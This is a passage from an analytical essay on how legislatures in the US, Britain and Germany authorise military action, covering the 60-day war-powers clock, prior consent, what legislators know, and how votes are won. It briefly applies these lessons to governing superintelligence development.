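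Hegseth's phrase "pauses or stops" combined two claims with different results. If the ceasefire paused the clock on day 36, Trump would have 24 days left when the fighting resumed, but if it ended the hostilities, he would get a new 60 days. Trump chose the second reading, and Semafor's *Trump seeks to deflate Iran authorization push* (2026) reported that the administration planned to reset the clock if the conflict resumed.

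David Crane, a former international prosecutor, rejected the idea of a pause in JURIST's *The 60-Day Clock Is Still Running*. He argued that Congress wrote one extension into the statute and limited it to 30 days for a safe withdrawal, so the lack of a ceasefire exception must be deliberate. This answers Hegseth well but is less effective against Trump's letter, because a president whose war really is over has done what section 5(b) requires.

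### The argument from intermittent hostilities

The letter follows an argument that several presidents have used. They argue that the clock measures one episode of hostilities and ends when the shooting stops. If shooting starts again, that is a new episode, which requires a new report within 48 hours and begins a new 60-day count. On this reading, an operation made up of short episodes can last for years without reaching day 60. Brian Finucane, a former State Department lawyer, calls this "salami slicing".

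Bridgeman and Finucane, writing in Just Security, trace the practice to the Reagan administration. In 1987 and 1988 American and Iranian forces fought repeatedly in the Persian Gulf over attacks on shipping. Reagan reported the clashes one at a time, sometimes adding that he considered the matter closed, although the conflict went on for at least ten months. When the government later defended some of the same actions before the International Court of Justice, it helped its case to show that Iran posed a continuing threat, and its lawyers asked the judges to look at a "recurring pattern of attacks".

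Obama reported strikes on the Islamic State group almost weekly in August and September 2014, before his administration decided that the authorization Congress had passed after the September 2001 attacks covered the campaign. Joe Biden reported separate rounds of strikes on Iran-backed militias in Iraq and Syria between October 2023 and January 2024. Crane writes that no earlier administration had claimed that a ceasefire suspends the clock. That may be right about ceasefires, but these precedents are similar, and a government lawyer would cite them.

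The premise has some merit. If a president answers an attack on an American base in October and another in January, it would be odd to say that the clock had been running in between, or that the United States had to leave the base in December. Anderson replies that earlier presidents generally made this argument only for actions they could plausibly describe as independent, with no clear expectation of more to come. In Iran, by contrast, Trump repeatedly threatened to resume the bombing, and Hegseth said that American forces were "locked and loaded" and could strike "at the push of a button".

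Anderson also points out that the statute does not require an exchange of fire, since imminent hostilities start the clock too. The executive's own 1975 definition covers a serious risk to American forces from hostile fire. By that definition, the clock was still running on 1 May even if nobody had fired since 7 April.

At the seminar in May, Finucane focused on the blockade. He cited the *Prize Cases*, in which the Supreme Court treated Abraham Lincoln's blockade of Southern ports as an act of war, and an Office of Legal Counsel opinion from the time of the Cuban missile crisis that took the same view. The administration had not published its reasoning. Finucane thought it might argue that a blockade rests mainly on the threat of force, or that American ships were only returning fire. He traced the second argument to a 1980 opinion, which suggested that a strictly defensive action might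 not count as introducing forces into hostilities. The Biden administration had relied on it for its operations against the Houthis in Yemen. Finucane found neither argument convincing for Iran. The defensive theory does fit a blockade badly, since the blockading navy is the side that stops the ships.

Bridgeman concluded that the clock had never stopped. The American firing on 19 April supports her, although shots at a ship that does not fire back may not be an "exchange" of fire, so Trump's statement could be literally accurate. Even if it was, it stopped being accurate on 4 May, when the United States began Project Freedom, an operation to protect commercial ships in the Strait of Hormuz, and American forces shot down Iranian drones and missiles and destroyed six speedboats. Hegseth called the operation "separate and distinct" from the earlier campaign. Trump suspended it two days later,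 but some exchanges of fire continued.

The administration also did not follow its own theory. If the blockade, the seizure of the ship and Project Freedom were new episodes, it should have reported each one separately. A 2023 law requires a report within 48 hours of any attack or hostilities involving American forces, "whether in an offensive or defensive capacity", unless Congress has authorized the operation or the president has already reported the incident. That report does not start the 60-day clock. Earlier presidents who relied on separate episodes had filed separate reports. Anderson noted that the Trump administration had publicly filed none by 8 May.

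The best reply from Congress relied on the wording of the statute. In a letter of 7 June (Office of Senator Kaine, 2026), Chuck Schumer, Tim Kaine and other Democratic senators stressed that section 5(b) requires the president to end "any use" of the armed forces that he reported, which is more than a halt in the shooting. They also cited a statement that the State Department's legal adviser had issued on 21 April, ten days before Trump's letter. He wrote that deciding whether an armed conflict has ended requires looking at both sides' intentions and actions, and by the senators' account he did not regard negotiations or a ceasefire as enough. As with Reagan in the Gulf, the government described the conflict as continuing when it justified itself under international law but as finished when it counted days for Congress.

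This reading also has a drawback. The United States had more than 50,000 service members in the Middle East, many of whom would have been there even without a war, and a president who had to pull back ships on day 60 would lose bargaining power during peace talks. Congress could have addressed this problem by extending the 60-day period for a few weeks, but Trump did not ask it to, and attempts in both chambers to end the war had narrowly failed.

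### Kosovo and the power of the purse

In 1999, Bill Clinton continued a military operation past day 60 in a different way. NATO began bombing Yugoslavia on 24 March in response to its government's violence against ethnic Albanians in Kosovo. Clinton reported to Congress two days later, so the 60-day limit expired on 25 May. The bombing continued until 10 June, for 79 days by the count in the D.C. Circuit's *Campbell v. Clinton* (2000).

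On 28 April the House voted on the war four times. It rejected a declaration of war by 427 to 2 and a withdrawal of American forces by 290 to 139. A resolution authorizing the air strikes, which the Senate had already passed, failed on a 213 to 213 tie. The House also voted 249 to 180 to block money for ground troops unless Congress specifically authorized them. Clinton had asked for about $6 billion for the campaign and refugee relief. Congress included more than $5 billion for Kosovo in a larger spending act, which he signed on 21 May, four days before the deadline.

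The Office of Legal Counsel advised that month that the funding amounted to authorization, and it published its reasons in December 2000. Section 8(a)(1) of the War Powers Resolution forbids inferring authority for hostilities from a spending act unless the act specifically authorizes them and states that it does so for the purposes of the resolution. The 1999 act never mentioned the resolution. The office argued that one Congress cannot bind a later one, so the section could only serve as guidance in doubtful cases.

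They then collected evidence that Congress knew what it was funding. The act described the operation as lasting until NATO chose to end it, and required a report on deployments planned up to the end of the fiscal year in September. Representative Pete Stark, who opposed the bill, had warned the House that the money would give Clinton the authorization he needed, and that without it he would have to withdraw by 25 May.

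The constitutional argument is sound, since a later Congress may approve a war in whatever form it likes, but it is much less certain that this Congress did so. Dennis Hastert, the speaker, told members that the House had misgivings about the president's policies but stood with the troops. Senator John Warner said that agreement on how the operations were being run was "not now the question". In a suit by 31 members of Congress, the trial judge remarked in a footnote that the act was not an authorization, but he dismissed the case because the members lacked standing. The appeals court upheld the dismissal, so no court decided whether the act authorized the war.

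Congress had designed the 60-day deadline to force a plain yes or no. By the time it arrived, American pilots were in combat, and a vote against the money looked like a vote against them. In April, 213 representatives voted to authorize the air strikes, and in May, 269 voted for the act that paid for them. Kosovo doesn't explain the whole difference, because the act also contained other military spending and relief for Central American countries that hurricanes had devastated. Still, the president could win the later vote more easily, and his lawyers counted it as authorization. The British government had a similar advantage in March 2003, because its troops were already in place when the Commons voted on Iraq.

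### Prior consent in Germany

In Germany, the cabinet decides on a military mission and asks the Bundestag to approve it, and the soldiers wait for the vote. The Parliamentary Participation Act sets no deadline for that vote. It hardly needs one, because delay hurts only the government, which therefore has a strong incentive to send a clear request early.

The act lets the government deploy forces before the Bundestag votes if danger is imminent and the deployment cannot wait, or if people need rescuing from special danger and a public debate would put their lives at risk. The government must still inform the Bundestag in a suitable way before and during the mission and ask for its consent without delay. If the Bundestag refuses, the mission must end.

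This exception resembles what the American clock was meant to be, a permission to act in an emergency and ask afterward. But the German government must promptly ask parliament for a vote, whereas an American president only has to send a report and can then continue for 60 days without approval. Even a prompt vote can come too late to matter. The first German military plane of the evacuation from Afghanistan reached Kabul on 16 August 2021, the Bundestag approved the mission on 25 August, and the last German evacuation flight left the next day.

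For minor missions, the act allows deployment without a vote. The government explains why a deployment is of low intensity and scope, and the request goes to all members as a printed paper. The law treats the Bundestag as having consented unless a parliamentary group or five percent of the members demands a debate within seven days. Typical cases are reconnaissance teams armed only for self-defense and individual soldiers on exchange with allied forces. Britain did not apply its convention to exchange pilots at all. The German procedure keeps such postings workable while requiring a week's notice and letting a small minority insist on a full vote.

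Germany's Federal Constitutional Court examined the emergency exception after an operation in Libya. On 26 February 2011, as the country descended into civil war, two German military transport planes with armed soldiers on board landed at Nafura and flew out 132 people, 22 of them Germans. The government regarded the flights as a humanitarian mission that did not need the Bundestag's consent, and never asked for it. The Green group in the Bundestag took the matter to the court, which ruled on 23 September 2015.

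The judges disagreed with the government about the nature of the mission, holding that the parliamentary reservation applies to armed deployments abroad whether or not they resemble war, and that a humanitarian purpose does not exempt them. They still rejected the Greens' complaint. The danger had been imminent, so the government could decide alone at first. Normally it would then have had to bring the matter to the Bundestag at once and recall the soldiers if members demanded it. But the operation ended before the Bundestag could have influenced it, so the government only had to give members a prompt and detailed account, not seek a formal vote.

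This follows from the court's view that the vote is how the Bundestag takes part in the decision to send soldiers. Once they are home, there is no decision left to make, and a vote would only express approval or blame. By the same logic, if the Bundestag refuses approval during an emergency mission, the mission must end, but the refusal does not make its beginning unlawful. Whether the government was entitled to act alone is a legal question, which the court reserved for itself.

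Under the ruling, a German government could still avoid a vote if it finished an operation quickly, just as the raid on Caracas was over before Congress could vote. It would have to satisfy a court that it could not have waited, but that judgment took more than four years for the flights from Libya, too late to stop them.

### Clocks and irreversible acts

A 60-day limit like the American one makes sense only if stopping on day 60 still achieves something. In war it usually does, because troops can come home and the killing can end, though nothing undoes the first 60 days. Stopping the development of superintelligence on day 60 would achieve much less if the system already existed by day 20. Even after ending the training run, the developer would still have the trained model, which it could copy or someone could steal.

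A developer could also use the argument from intermittent hostilities. Companies already train models in stages, with pauses for testing, and each stage could be treated as a separate project with its own 60 days. A rule would have to count what a developer had built up across all its stages, because if it counted only days of continuous work, a developer could restart the clock by stopping briefly on day 59.

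Requiring prior consent avoids both problems, but the rule must address the claim that there is no time for a vote. For superintelligence, the claim would probably be that a rival is about to build it first. Germany can accept the risk of letting its government act alone in an emergency because the Bundestag can still recall the soldiers, and because most operations that end before a vote are small rescues. If a developer finished a superintelligent system under an emergency exception, the legislature would have nothing to recall, and under the German court's 2015 reasoning the developer would owe it only a prompt and detailed account.

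## What legislators know when they vote

Even a timely vote protects the public only if legislators know roughly what they are approving. On questions of war, most of what they know comes from the executive that wants their consent. Its agencies collect the intelligence, its lawyers judge whether the action is lawful, and its ministers decide how much of this to pass on. American legislators approved military action in formally valid votes in 1964 and 2002, as did British legislators in 2003. Each time, the executive had written doubts that most of those voting had not read.

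### The Gulf of Tonkin, 1964

On 2 August 1964 North Vietnamese boats fired on the *Maddox*, an American destroyer in the Gulf of Tonkin. Two days later its commander reported "being under continuous torpedo attack". President Lyndon Johnson told congressional leaders that he would bomb North Vietnamese targets in response. He also asked for a resolution allowing him to take "all necessary measures" to repel armed attacks and prevent further aggression.

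According to the Senate Historical Office's *Chairman J. William Fulbright and the 1964 Tonkin Gulf Resolution* (2023), two Senate committees heard the administration's witnesses in closed session for little more than an hour and a half. Senator Wayne Morse, acting on a tip from a Pentagon officer, asked whether North Vietnam might have seen recent covert operations as a provocation. Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, said no, although the *Maddox* had been supporting a South Vietnamese covert operation when North Vietnamese boats fired at it on 2 August. The Senate agreed to limit debate to three hours and passed the resolution on 7 August by 88 to 2. The House passed it by 416 to 0 after 40 minutes, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reports.

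The administration did not tell Congress that it had drafted the resolution months earlier and kept it ready for a suitable moment. It also did not pass on a cable that the commander of the *Maddox* had sent within hours of his first report. He wrote that many of the reported radar contacts and torpedoes "appear doubtful" and suggested a complete evaluation before any further action.

Johnson may still have believed the attack happened. An account by the NSA, the US agency that intercepts foreign communications, says his approach to Congress relied mainly on intercepted North Vietnamese messages. The agency's own historian, Robert Hanyok, concluded decades later in *Skunks, Bogies, Silent Hounds, and the Flying Fish* that the attack of 4 August never happened, and that the agency had presented the intercepts in a way that kept officials from getting a full account of events. An internal rebuttal,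 the NSA's *The Gulf of Tonkin Mystery* (2005), disputed some of his claims but acknowledged that many historians now doubt the attack. McNamara still called it "probable" in his 1995 memoir, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Encounters in the Tonkin Gulf*. So the executive gave Congress bad information that it had partly misread itself, and left out the cable that would have made senators suspicious.

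J. William Fulbright, who steered the Gulf of Tonkin Resolution through the Senate, later wrote that Congress had authorized a war "without knowing that it was doing so". The Council on Foreign Relations' *The 1964 Gulf of Tonkin Resolution* disputes this, because senators repeatedly debated how much the text would allow. When Senator John Sherman Cooper asked whether it let the president use force that could lead to war, Fulbright said yes, and added that the administration had no wish to widen the conflict. Senators therefore understood the power they were granting and relied on an assurance about how it would be used. By the end of 1965, more than 150,000 American combat troops were in South Vietnam.

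The missing cable might not have changed many votes. Polls showed 85% of Americans behind Johnson's response, and an election was three months away. But it would have been hard to justify limiting the debate to three hours if legislators had known that the officer on the spot was asking for more time to find out what had happened.

### The American estimate on Iraq, 2002

In September 2002, as the Bush administration pressed for authority to attack Iraq, the intelligence agencies had not yet produced a National Intelligence Estimate, or joint judgment, of Iraq's weapons. Senators on the Intelligence Committee had to request one. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document*, these estimates commonly take months, but officials finished this one in weeks.

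Northern Nevada Business Weekly's *Bush Speech Overstated Iraq Report; al-Qaida Link Wasn't Definite* reported that the CIA delivered the classified text to congressional committees only on the evening of 1 October. Several senators asked about the text's caveats at a closed hearing the next day. The Senate voted in the early hours of 11 October.

A week before the vote, the CIA also released an unclassified version to the public. The Carnegie Endowment (2004), a foreign-policy think tank, compared the two texts and found "striking differences", which it described as misrepresentation by the intelligence community itself. The Senate Intelligence Committee reached a similar view in July 2004, blaming systematic alteration more than haste. Its examples included a passage on chemical weapons in which analysts had admitted, in the classified version, to having "little specific information" about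 Iraq's stockpile.

Every senator was allowed to read the 92-page classified estimate on Iraq. *Few senators read Iraq NIE report*, The Hill's 2007 survey of the senators who had voted, found that 22 said they had read all of it, while the offices of 38 said the senators had not or could not recall. In 2004, The Washington Post had put the number of readers at six, citing logs that senators had to sign, but the committee's staff later said that no such record existed. A former intelligence staffer was certain that the figure was below ten. The survey probably overstates the number, since by 2007 the war had gone badly and few politicians would have wanted to admit to skipping the evidence.

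Many senators relied instead on staff memos and on briefings from Colin Powell, Donald Rumsfeld and CIA director George Tenet. John Kerry, who voted for the war, said he had read only the summary because he "got it from them straight". Ben Nelson, another supporter, said he had read the parts he thought most important.

Senators who read the whole estimate still disagreed about the war. Patrick Leahy said it was enough to make him oppose the war, Pat Roberts said it convinced him that Saddam Hussein had the weapons, and Joe Biden said he read it and voted in favor. Russ Feingold voted no after briefings and a look at a draft. The readers at least knew which of the agencies' conclusions were guesses, but they could not quote the text in open debate because it was secret.

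### The British dossier

On 24 September 2002 Tony Blair's government published a dossier on Iraq's weapons, and Blair presented it to Parliament the same day. The Joint Intelligence Committee, which assesses intelligence for ministers, took responsibility for the text, but Blair wrote the foreword, where he said he believed the intelligence had "established beyond doubt" that Iraq had continued to produce chemical and biological weapons.

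John Chilcot's official Iraq Inquiry, which reported in 2016, found that the intelligence had not established beyond doubt that Iraq was still producing chemical and biological weapons, as Tony Blair had claimed in his foreword to the government's 2002 dossier. The Joint Intelligence Committee had judged only that Iraq was still producing chemical and biological agents. The body of the dossier also made clear that Iraq could not build a nuclear weapon while sanctions remained effective. But members of Parliament were unlikely to notice that the foreword carried less authority than the rest of the dossier. The Inquiry thought the committee should have corrected Blair.

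The Inquiry found no evidence that Blair's office had improperly influenced the text or that anyone had improperly included intelligence. Specialists in the defense ministry had questioned how certain some judgments sounded, and one of them, Brian Jones, recorded his reservations in writing. The Inquiry found no sign that the other members of the committee knew about his note. Like the *Maddox* cable, the note was a written doubt from someone close to the evidence that did not reach the people who needed it.

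Blair also had no better answer to withhold from Parliament on whether Iraq still had weapons of mass destruction. On 18 March 2003 he told the Commons it was "palpably absurd" to think that Saddam had destroyed them. The Iraq Inquiry found that neither the intelligence committee nor policy officials had ever examined that possibility. The gap between what Blair told members and what the committee had told him was wider on terrorism. He said that terrorists might obtain such weapons and that this was "a real and present danger" to Britain, but the Inquiry found no basis in the committee's assessments for seeing Iraq itself as that kind of threat. The committee had also warned him that an invasion would increase the danger from al-Qaida.

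Members of Parliament could have doubted Tony Blair's claims about Iraqi weapons without seeing any secret papers. The UN's nuclear inspectors reported on 7 March 2003 that they had seen no sign of renewed nuclear work in Iraq. Robin Cook, who resigned from the cabinet over the war, told the Commons on 17 March that Iraq probably had no weapons of mass destruction "in the commonly understood sense". The Iraq Inquiry cited Cook as proof that a minister could draw different conclusions from the same information.

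### The Attorney General's two answers

The government's legal case depended on three United Nations resolutions. Resolution 678 authorized force against Iraq in 1990, resolution 687 set the ceasefire terms in 1991, and in November 2002 resolution 1441 gave Iraq a "final opportunity" to disarm. Ministers argued that Iraq had wasted that opportunity, and that this revived the 1990 authorization to use force. Peter Goldsmith, the Attorney General, had to advise whether this argument worked without a further resolution, which Britain was trying and failing to obtain.

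On 7 March 2003 the Attorney General, Lord Goldsmith, sent Blair 13 pages of advice. He thought one could make "a reasonable case" for the revival argument, but he would not be confident of winning in court. The safest course, he advised, was another resolution. He said the argument would also need hard evidence that Iraq was not cooperating, and that the views of the UN inspectors would be highly significant.

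Four days later the head of the armed forces and a senior government lawyer asked Goldsmith for a plain yes or no, on behalf of the soldiers and civil servants who would have to act. By 13 March he had decided that the "better view" was that the war would be lawful. The next day his office asked Blair to confirm that Iraq had breached its obligations, since this was a judgment for the prime minister. Blair's private secretary replied on 15 March that this was Blair's "unequivocal" view. Neither letter mentioned the inspectors. The Inquiry could not establish what evidence Blair had relied on.

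On 17 March Goldsmith gave Parliament a one-page written answer that set out a legal basis for war without the opposing arguments. The cabinet received the same text but not his advice of 7 March. The Iraq Inquiry held that Goldsmith had not misled the cabinet, but that ministers should have known about the legal uncertainties, given the gravity of the decision. A few ministers had read the earlier advice, and none of them asked why he had changed his mind. Most members of Parliament could not have asked, because they did not know the earlier advice existed. The foreign secretary, Jack Straw, did send the chairman of the Commons foreign affairs committee a more detailed legal paper that day, according to another part of the Inquiry's report.

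The short answer stated the conclusion Goldsmith had reached by then, and lawyers are entitled to change their minds. But members who voted on 18 March could not tell that he had seen only a "reasonable case" for that conclusion ten days before he gave it, or that it relied on Blair's own view of the facts. The Inquiry accepted that a defeat in the Commons could still have kept Britain out of the invasion.

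### Syria, 2013

In August 2013, before the Commons debated striking Syria over a chemical attack near Damascus, David Cameron's government gave members more information. It published a summary of its legal position and a letter from the chairman of the Joint Intelligence Committee, who judged it highly likely that the Syrian government was responsible. Because the chairman signed the letter himself, members could distinguish his assessment from the prime minister's beliefs. The Commons still rejected the government's motion by 13 votes.

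Better information probably did not cause Parliament's refusal to back military action in Syria. According to Strong, the debate focused heavily on whether the Iraq war had been a mistake, and the defeat owed a good deal to "woolly strategic thinking" by Cameron. Members could accept that Syria's government had used chemical weapons and still doubt that bombing would help. The legal document was also only a summary. The vote does suggest that a misleading case for war makes later cases harder to win, because members still remembered the case for Iraq ten years later.

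### What the German government must disclose

Germany's Parliamentary Participation Act requires a government request to deploy troops to state the mission's legal basis and the forces' capabilities, along with the mandate's practical limits. The government must submit the request in good time before the mission starts, then report regularly to the Bundestag on the mission and on conditions in the area.

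This gives members a precise description of what they are approving, but much less help in judging the reasons for it. The required contents do not include intelligence assessments or legal arguments against the mission. The reporting duty is also vague. In 2007 the Bundestag's research service described it as only a general obligation, and noted that usually only the government has information about its deployments. The original bill's explanatory notes had called for evaluations of each mission, but the government replied that this was not binding because the act itself did not mention evaluations.

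A 2016 reform bill from the governing parties in the Bundestag, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Fortentwicklung der parlamentarischen Beteiligung*, would have made evaluations compulsory. It would also have required the government to inform the Bundestag as early as possible about concrete planning with allies, so that members were not left to ratify what governments had already agreed.

The German government shares information about special forces more narrowly. In November 2006 it agreed with the leaders of the parliamentary groups to brief the chairs, deputy chairs and party spokespeople of the defense and foreign affairs committees before a deployment begins and after important operations, as far as this is safe. The spokespeople may pass the information on only to their group leaders, in confidence. In December 2008 the Bundestag also asked for a summary every six months. The Bundestag must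 still approve the armed mission in which the special forces take part.

### Secrecy and the remedies

Governments have good reasons for some of this secrecy. If the United States had published its intercepts in 1964, North Vietnam would have learned which messages the Americans could read. Publishing details of a raid can get soldiers killed. The usual argument for keeping legal advice and cabinet discussions secret is that it allows candor. When Straw vetoed the release of cabinet minutes in 2009, he argued that ministers must be able to challenge one another without fear that critics will later hold their discarded views against them.

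These reasons fit the cases above poorly. The commander's doubts could have been shared with the senators already meeting in closed session. Admitting that the agencies had "little specific information" exposes no source, although it does reveal to an enemy how little they know. Goldsmith's advice was a legal argument about published resolutions. In a Commons debate (Hansard, 2004), a member denied that any firm convention forbade its release, because the government had given its lawyers' advice to an earlier inquiry into arms sales to Iraq and that advice had been published in full. Publishing Goldsmith's doubts before the war would have embarrassed the government and perhaps worried its soldiers, but a government that asks for consent has to accept some of both.

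Agencies also tend to keep more secret than they need to. In June 2004, more than a year after the invasion, the CIA answered a request for the Iraq estimate with a copy with text on only 14 of its 93 pages, according to the National Security Archive (2004), a research group that collects declassified documents.

Inquiries have corrected the record, but slowly:

| Vote | What most legislators had not read | When it came out |
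|---|---|---|
| 7 August 1964, Gulf of Tonkin | The commander's doubts | By 1968, through a Senate committee's investigation |
| | The NSA's analysis of its intercepts | From 30 November 2005, when the agency began releasing its files |
| 11 October 2002, Iraq (US Senate) | The doubts in the classified estimate | In part on 18 July 2003; more fully in July 2004 |
| 18 March 2003, Iraq (UK) | The legal advice of 7 March | April 2005, after a leak |

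In all these cases the documents appeared after the fighting had begun, too late to inform the members who had already voted. Inquiries can still discourage the next government from overstating its case, and the experience of Iraq may partly explain why the 2013 letter was published.

Remedies applied before the vote also have weaknesses. Opening the full text to every member, as the Senate did in 2002, helps only if members read it. Briefing a few trusted members, as Germany does for special forces, keeps secrets better, but the others have to rely on their colleagues' word when they vote. SWP (2007) proposed a Bundestag committee for deployments, with a subcommittee for secret operations, that would prepare the votes and monitor the missions. The committee's members would have the time and background to read a 92-page estimate, but over the years they might grow close to the officials who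 brief them.

Evidence about superintelligence would start one step further from legislators, inside a company. The developer would run the safety tests and choose which results to send to the government, which would then choose what to tell legislators. Developers could fairly refuse to publish details that would help a rival or a thief copy the system. The equivalents of the *Maddox* cable and Brian Jones's note would be a report of a failed test or an engineer's written objection, which would usually reveal much less of that detail. Legislators would need to receive such documents directly and have their own technical staff to read them, because a summary by the developer or by a minister who favored the project could leave out the doubts.

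## How the vote is won or lost

A legislature can vote in good time and with good information and still not be free to refuse, because the government controls much of what would happen after a refusal. The government can send troops to the border before the debate, so that voting no means withdrawing them in front of the enemy. It can also stake its own survival on the result, so that its supporters must choose between stopping a war and keeping their party in office. Between 2001 and 2013, leaders in Germany, Britain and the United States asked for consent to military action under very different pressures, and the legislature voted no only once.

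### Schröder's confidence vote

On 7 November 2001, eight weeks after the 11 September attacks, Gerhard Schröder's government asked the Bundestag for a mandate to send up to 3,900 soldiers to Operation Enduring Freedom, the American-led campaign against al-Qaida and the Taliban. According to the chronology in the Bundestag's *Vertrauensfrage des Bundeskanzlers* (2014), only the PDS, the successor to East Germany's ruling party, opposed the request in the foreign affairs committee. The parties in favor held 628 of the 666 seats.

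Resistance to the mission came from inside Schröder's coalition of Social Democrats and Greens. On 11 November eight Greens published a paper explaining why they would vote no, and a newspaper reported that four Social Democrats had also decided against it. The mandate would still have passed easily with votes from the Christian Democrats and the Free Democrats, but Schröder had recently needed the opposition's help to approve a mission in Macedonia and did not want to need it again.

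On 13 November he tied the mandate to a confidence vote. Under Article 68 of the constitution, a chancellor who loses such a vote may ask the federal president to dissolve the Bundestag. Chancellors had used the article three times before, but none had combined it with a policy decision. The Christian Democrats and the Free Democrats announced the same day that they would now vote no, since they could not express confidence in a government they opposed.

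Members cast one ballot on both questions, but the thresholds differed. The mandate needed only more yes votes than no votes, while the confidence motion needed 334 yes votes, a majority of all members. The coalition had 340 members on the day. If all eight Greens had voted no and everyone else had voted as they did, Schröder would have won the mandate by 332 votes to 330 but lost the confidence vote. The eight could therefore no longer stop the mission by opposing it, though they could bring down the government.

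The eight divided their votes, with four voting yes. Steffi Lemke, a member of the group, told the chamber that they had agreed to halve their no votes so that the coalition could continue, and that their view of the war had not changed. The Bundestag's *Plenarprotokoll 14/202*, the verbatim record of 16 November, gives the result as 336 to 326, two more yes votes than Schröder needed.

All members of the Social Democrats' parliamentary group voted yes, though some opposed the mission. Rüdiger Veit read a statement for himself and 15 colleagues who thought war was the wrong way to fight terrorism. He said they would have voted no if they had not supported the government's social policies and feared a government further to the right. Christa Lörcher, who was unwilling to vote yes, had left the group the day before and voted no. Friedrich Merz, who led the Christian Democrats in the Bundestag,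 said that her regional party had first asked her to give up her seat.

On the other side, 285 Christian Democrats and Free Democrats voted against a mission that their leaders had said they supported. Merz told Schröder that his party would have voted yes if the deployment and the question of confidence had been put separately. Gerald Häfner, a Green who voted with the government, complained that nobody could tell who supported the deployment. The vote is a poor record of what members thought about Afghanistan, because at least 20 opponents of the mission voted for it and hundreds of its supporters voted against it.

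Schröder defended the confidence vote by arguing that a decision of such weight, with others likely to follow, required a chancellor who could rely on his own majority, and that allies needed to know Germany was dependable. He denied that he was restricting members' freedom of conscience, since the constitution provides for confidence votes as well as for that freedom. Kurt Biedenkopf, the Christian Democratic premier of Saxony, replied that accepting the broad majority on offer would have shown the allies Germany's reliability more clearly. His reply is convincing about the mandate, which was never in danger, but Schröder's argument makes more sense as a defense of the coalition.

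The dissenters got concessions in return for their votes. The Greens' party council had asked for written clarifications, including one that German soldiers would fight only al-Qaida and its supporters. The government published an explanatory statement the day before the vote, and the two coalition parties passed a joint resolution meant to make it easier to vote yes. A threat to vote no can win concessions even when the members who make it cannot risk carrying it out.

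The Irish Times' *Germany votes to deploy troops* quotes a jubilant Schröder saying the coalition had "held together, even in a difficult situation". He had not needed the confidence vote to win approval for the mission. A chancellor whose mandate was at risk could also use a confidence vote, and it would work best on members who, like the 16 Social Democrats, feared the alternative government more than the war.

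### The Commons vote on Iraq

Tony Blair asked the House of Commons to approve the invasion of Iraq on 18 March 2003, two days before it began. RFE/RL (2003), the American-funded broadcaster, reported that about 45,000 British troops had already deployed. Blair used their presence as an argument in his opening speech. He told members the choice was "to stand British troops down now and turn back" or to hold firm, and asked who would celebrate if Britain took its troops out of the Gulf.

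Blair's party was badly divided. On 26 February, the government asked only for support for the United Nations' efforts to disarm Iraq, but 199 members backed an amendment calling the case for war unproven. Dawn's *Blair suffers MPs revolt over Iraq* (2003) reported that at least 120 of them were thought to be Labour members. Robin Cook and two junior ministers resigned from the government.

The text of the motion, printed in full in Hansard's *HC Deb 18 March 2003 vol 401 cc760-858* (2003), added to the pressure. In it, Blair asked members to support the use of "all means necessary" to disarm Iraq, to offer "wholehearted support" to the forces in the Middle East, and to welcome a peace plan for Israelis and Palestinians. Members who opposed the war had to vote against the whole motion or find another way to object.

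The rebels proposed an amendment stating that the case for war in Iraq had not yet been established. It failed by 217 votes to 396, according to *Iraq — Case for war not established* (2003), on the parliamentary vote-tracking site TheyWorkForYou. A British newspaper report quoted in Power Line's *Blair Demolishes Opposition, Carries Vote* (2003) put the number of Labour rebels that day at up to 139, more than half of the party's backbenchers, despite "a day of arm-twisting by the whips", the party managers who press members to follow the leadership.

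The Commons then passed the main motion by 412 to 149, with 68 fewer votes against the government than on the amendment. TheyWorkForYou's *Iraq — Declaration of War* (2003) lists 94 members as absent from the main vote, up from 42 on the amendment, while the government gained 16 votes. These are net changes, but they suggest that most of the members who stopped opposing the government after the amendment failed stayed away rather than vote for the war. Saying that the case for war was not yet made was easier than voting down the government while soldiers waited at the border.

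Blair came close to making the motion a question of confidence, though he did not formally do so. The Institute for Government notes that he had indicated he could not commit troops without the Commons' support. In the debate he described the government's majority as "at risk" and said of a retreat, "I will not be party to such a course." Labour members could easily hear this as a threat to resign, and a month later Blair told a newspaper that he had warned his family he might lose his job. A Labour member who voted no therefore risked removing the prime minister who had won the party two large election victories.

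Some members did change their minds because of the arguments. Hugh Bayley, a Labour member, said in the debate that he had opposed acting without a further United Nations resolution until France made clear it would veto one. Like the government, he blamed France rather than Blair.

Blair won because the Conservatives supported him. Their leader, Iain Duncan Smith, told the House that his party could have found a way to vote no, having criticized the government's case and its planning for the aftermath, but would support the war in the national interest. Three Conservative spokesmen resigned over that decision, according to RTÉ's *MPs vote with government on Iraq action*. The rebel amendment would have passed if 90 members on the government's side had changed their votes, and the Conservatives had more than 160 seats, so even the biggest revolt in Blair's own party could not defeat him while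 they supported him. Strong argues that Conservative support for the war also helped neutralize Iraq as an issue at the 2005 election.

### Cameron's defeat

On 21 August 2013 a chemical attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. David Cameron, who led a coalition of Conservatives and Liberal Democrats, recalled the Commons from its summer recess to debate a response on 29 August. He had discussed possible strikes with Barack Obama but had not committed British forces to any.

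Cameron weakened his motion to attract votes. According to Hansard's *Syria and the Use of Chemical Weapons* (2013), he asked the Commons to agree that a strong response to the attack "may, if necessary, require military action" that was legal, proportionate and meant to deter further use of chemical weapons. Under the motion, the United Nations Security Council would hear from its weapons inspectors first, and the Commons would vote again before any direct British involvement. Labour's closing speaker said the government had conceded this second vote only late the previous day.

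Ed Miliband, the Labour leader, proposed an amendment with a similar sequence but stricter conditions. Labour wanted "compelling evidence" that the Syrian government was responsible, a Security Council vote (whether or not it passed), and a time limit on any action. Cameron said the amendment had "much to commend it" but complained that it did not blame the Syrian president, Bashar al-Assad, or state that chemical weapons had caused the deaths.

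UK Parliament's *House of Commons debate on Syria* (2013) records that the Commons rejected Labour's amendment by 332 votes to 220 and the government's motion by 285 to 272. Most of the 285 members who opposed the motion had probably just voted for the amendment, which also left military action open. So although neither text passed, a large majority of members had voted for one conditional route to force or the other.

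Cameron announced at once that he understood Parliament did not want British military action and that the government would act accordingly. The law did not require this, and he had some political room to try again. The defeated motion was preliminary and would not have authorized any strikes, so he could have waited for the inspectors' report and returned with wording closer to Labour's, but he treated the vote as final.

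### Rival explanations for the refusal

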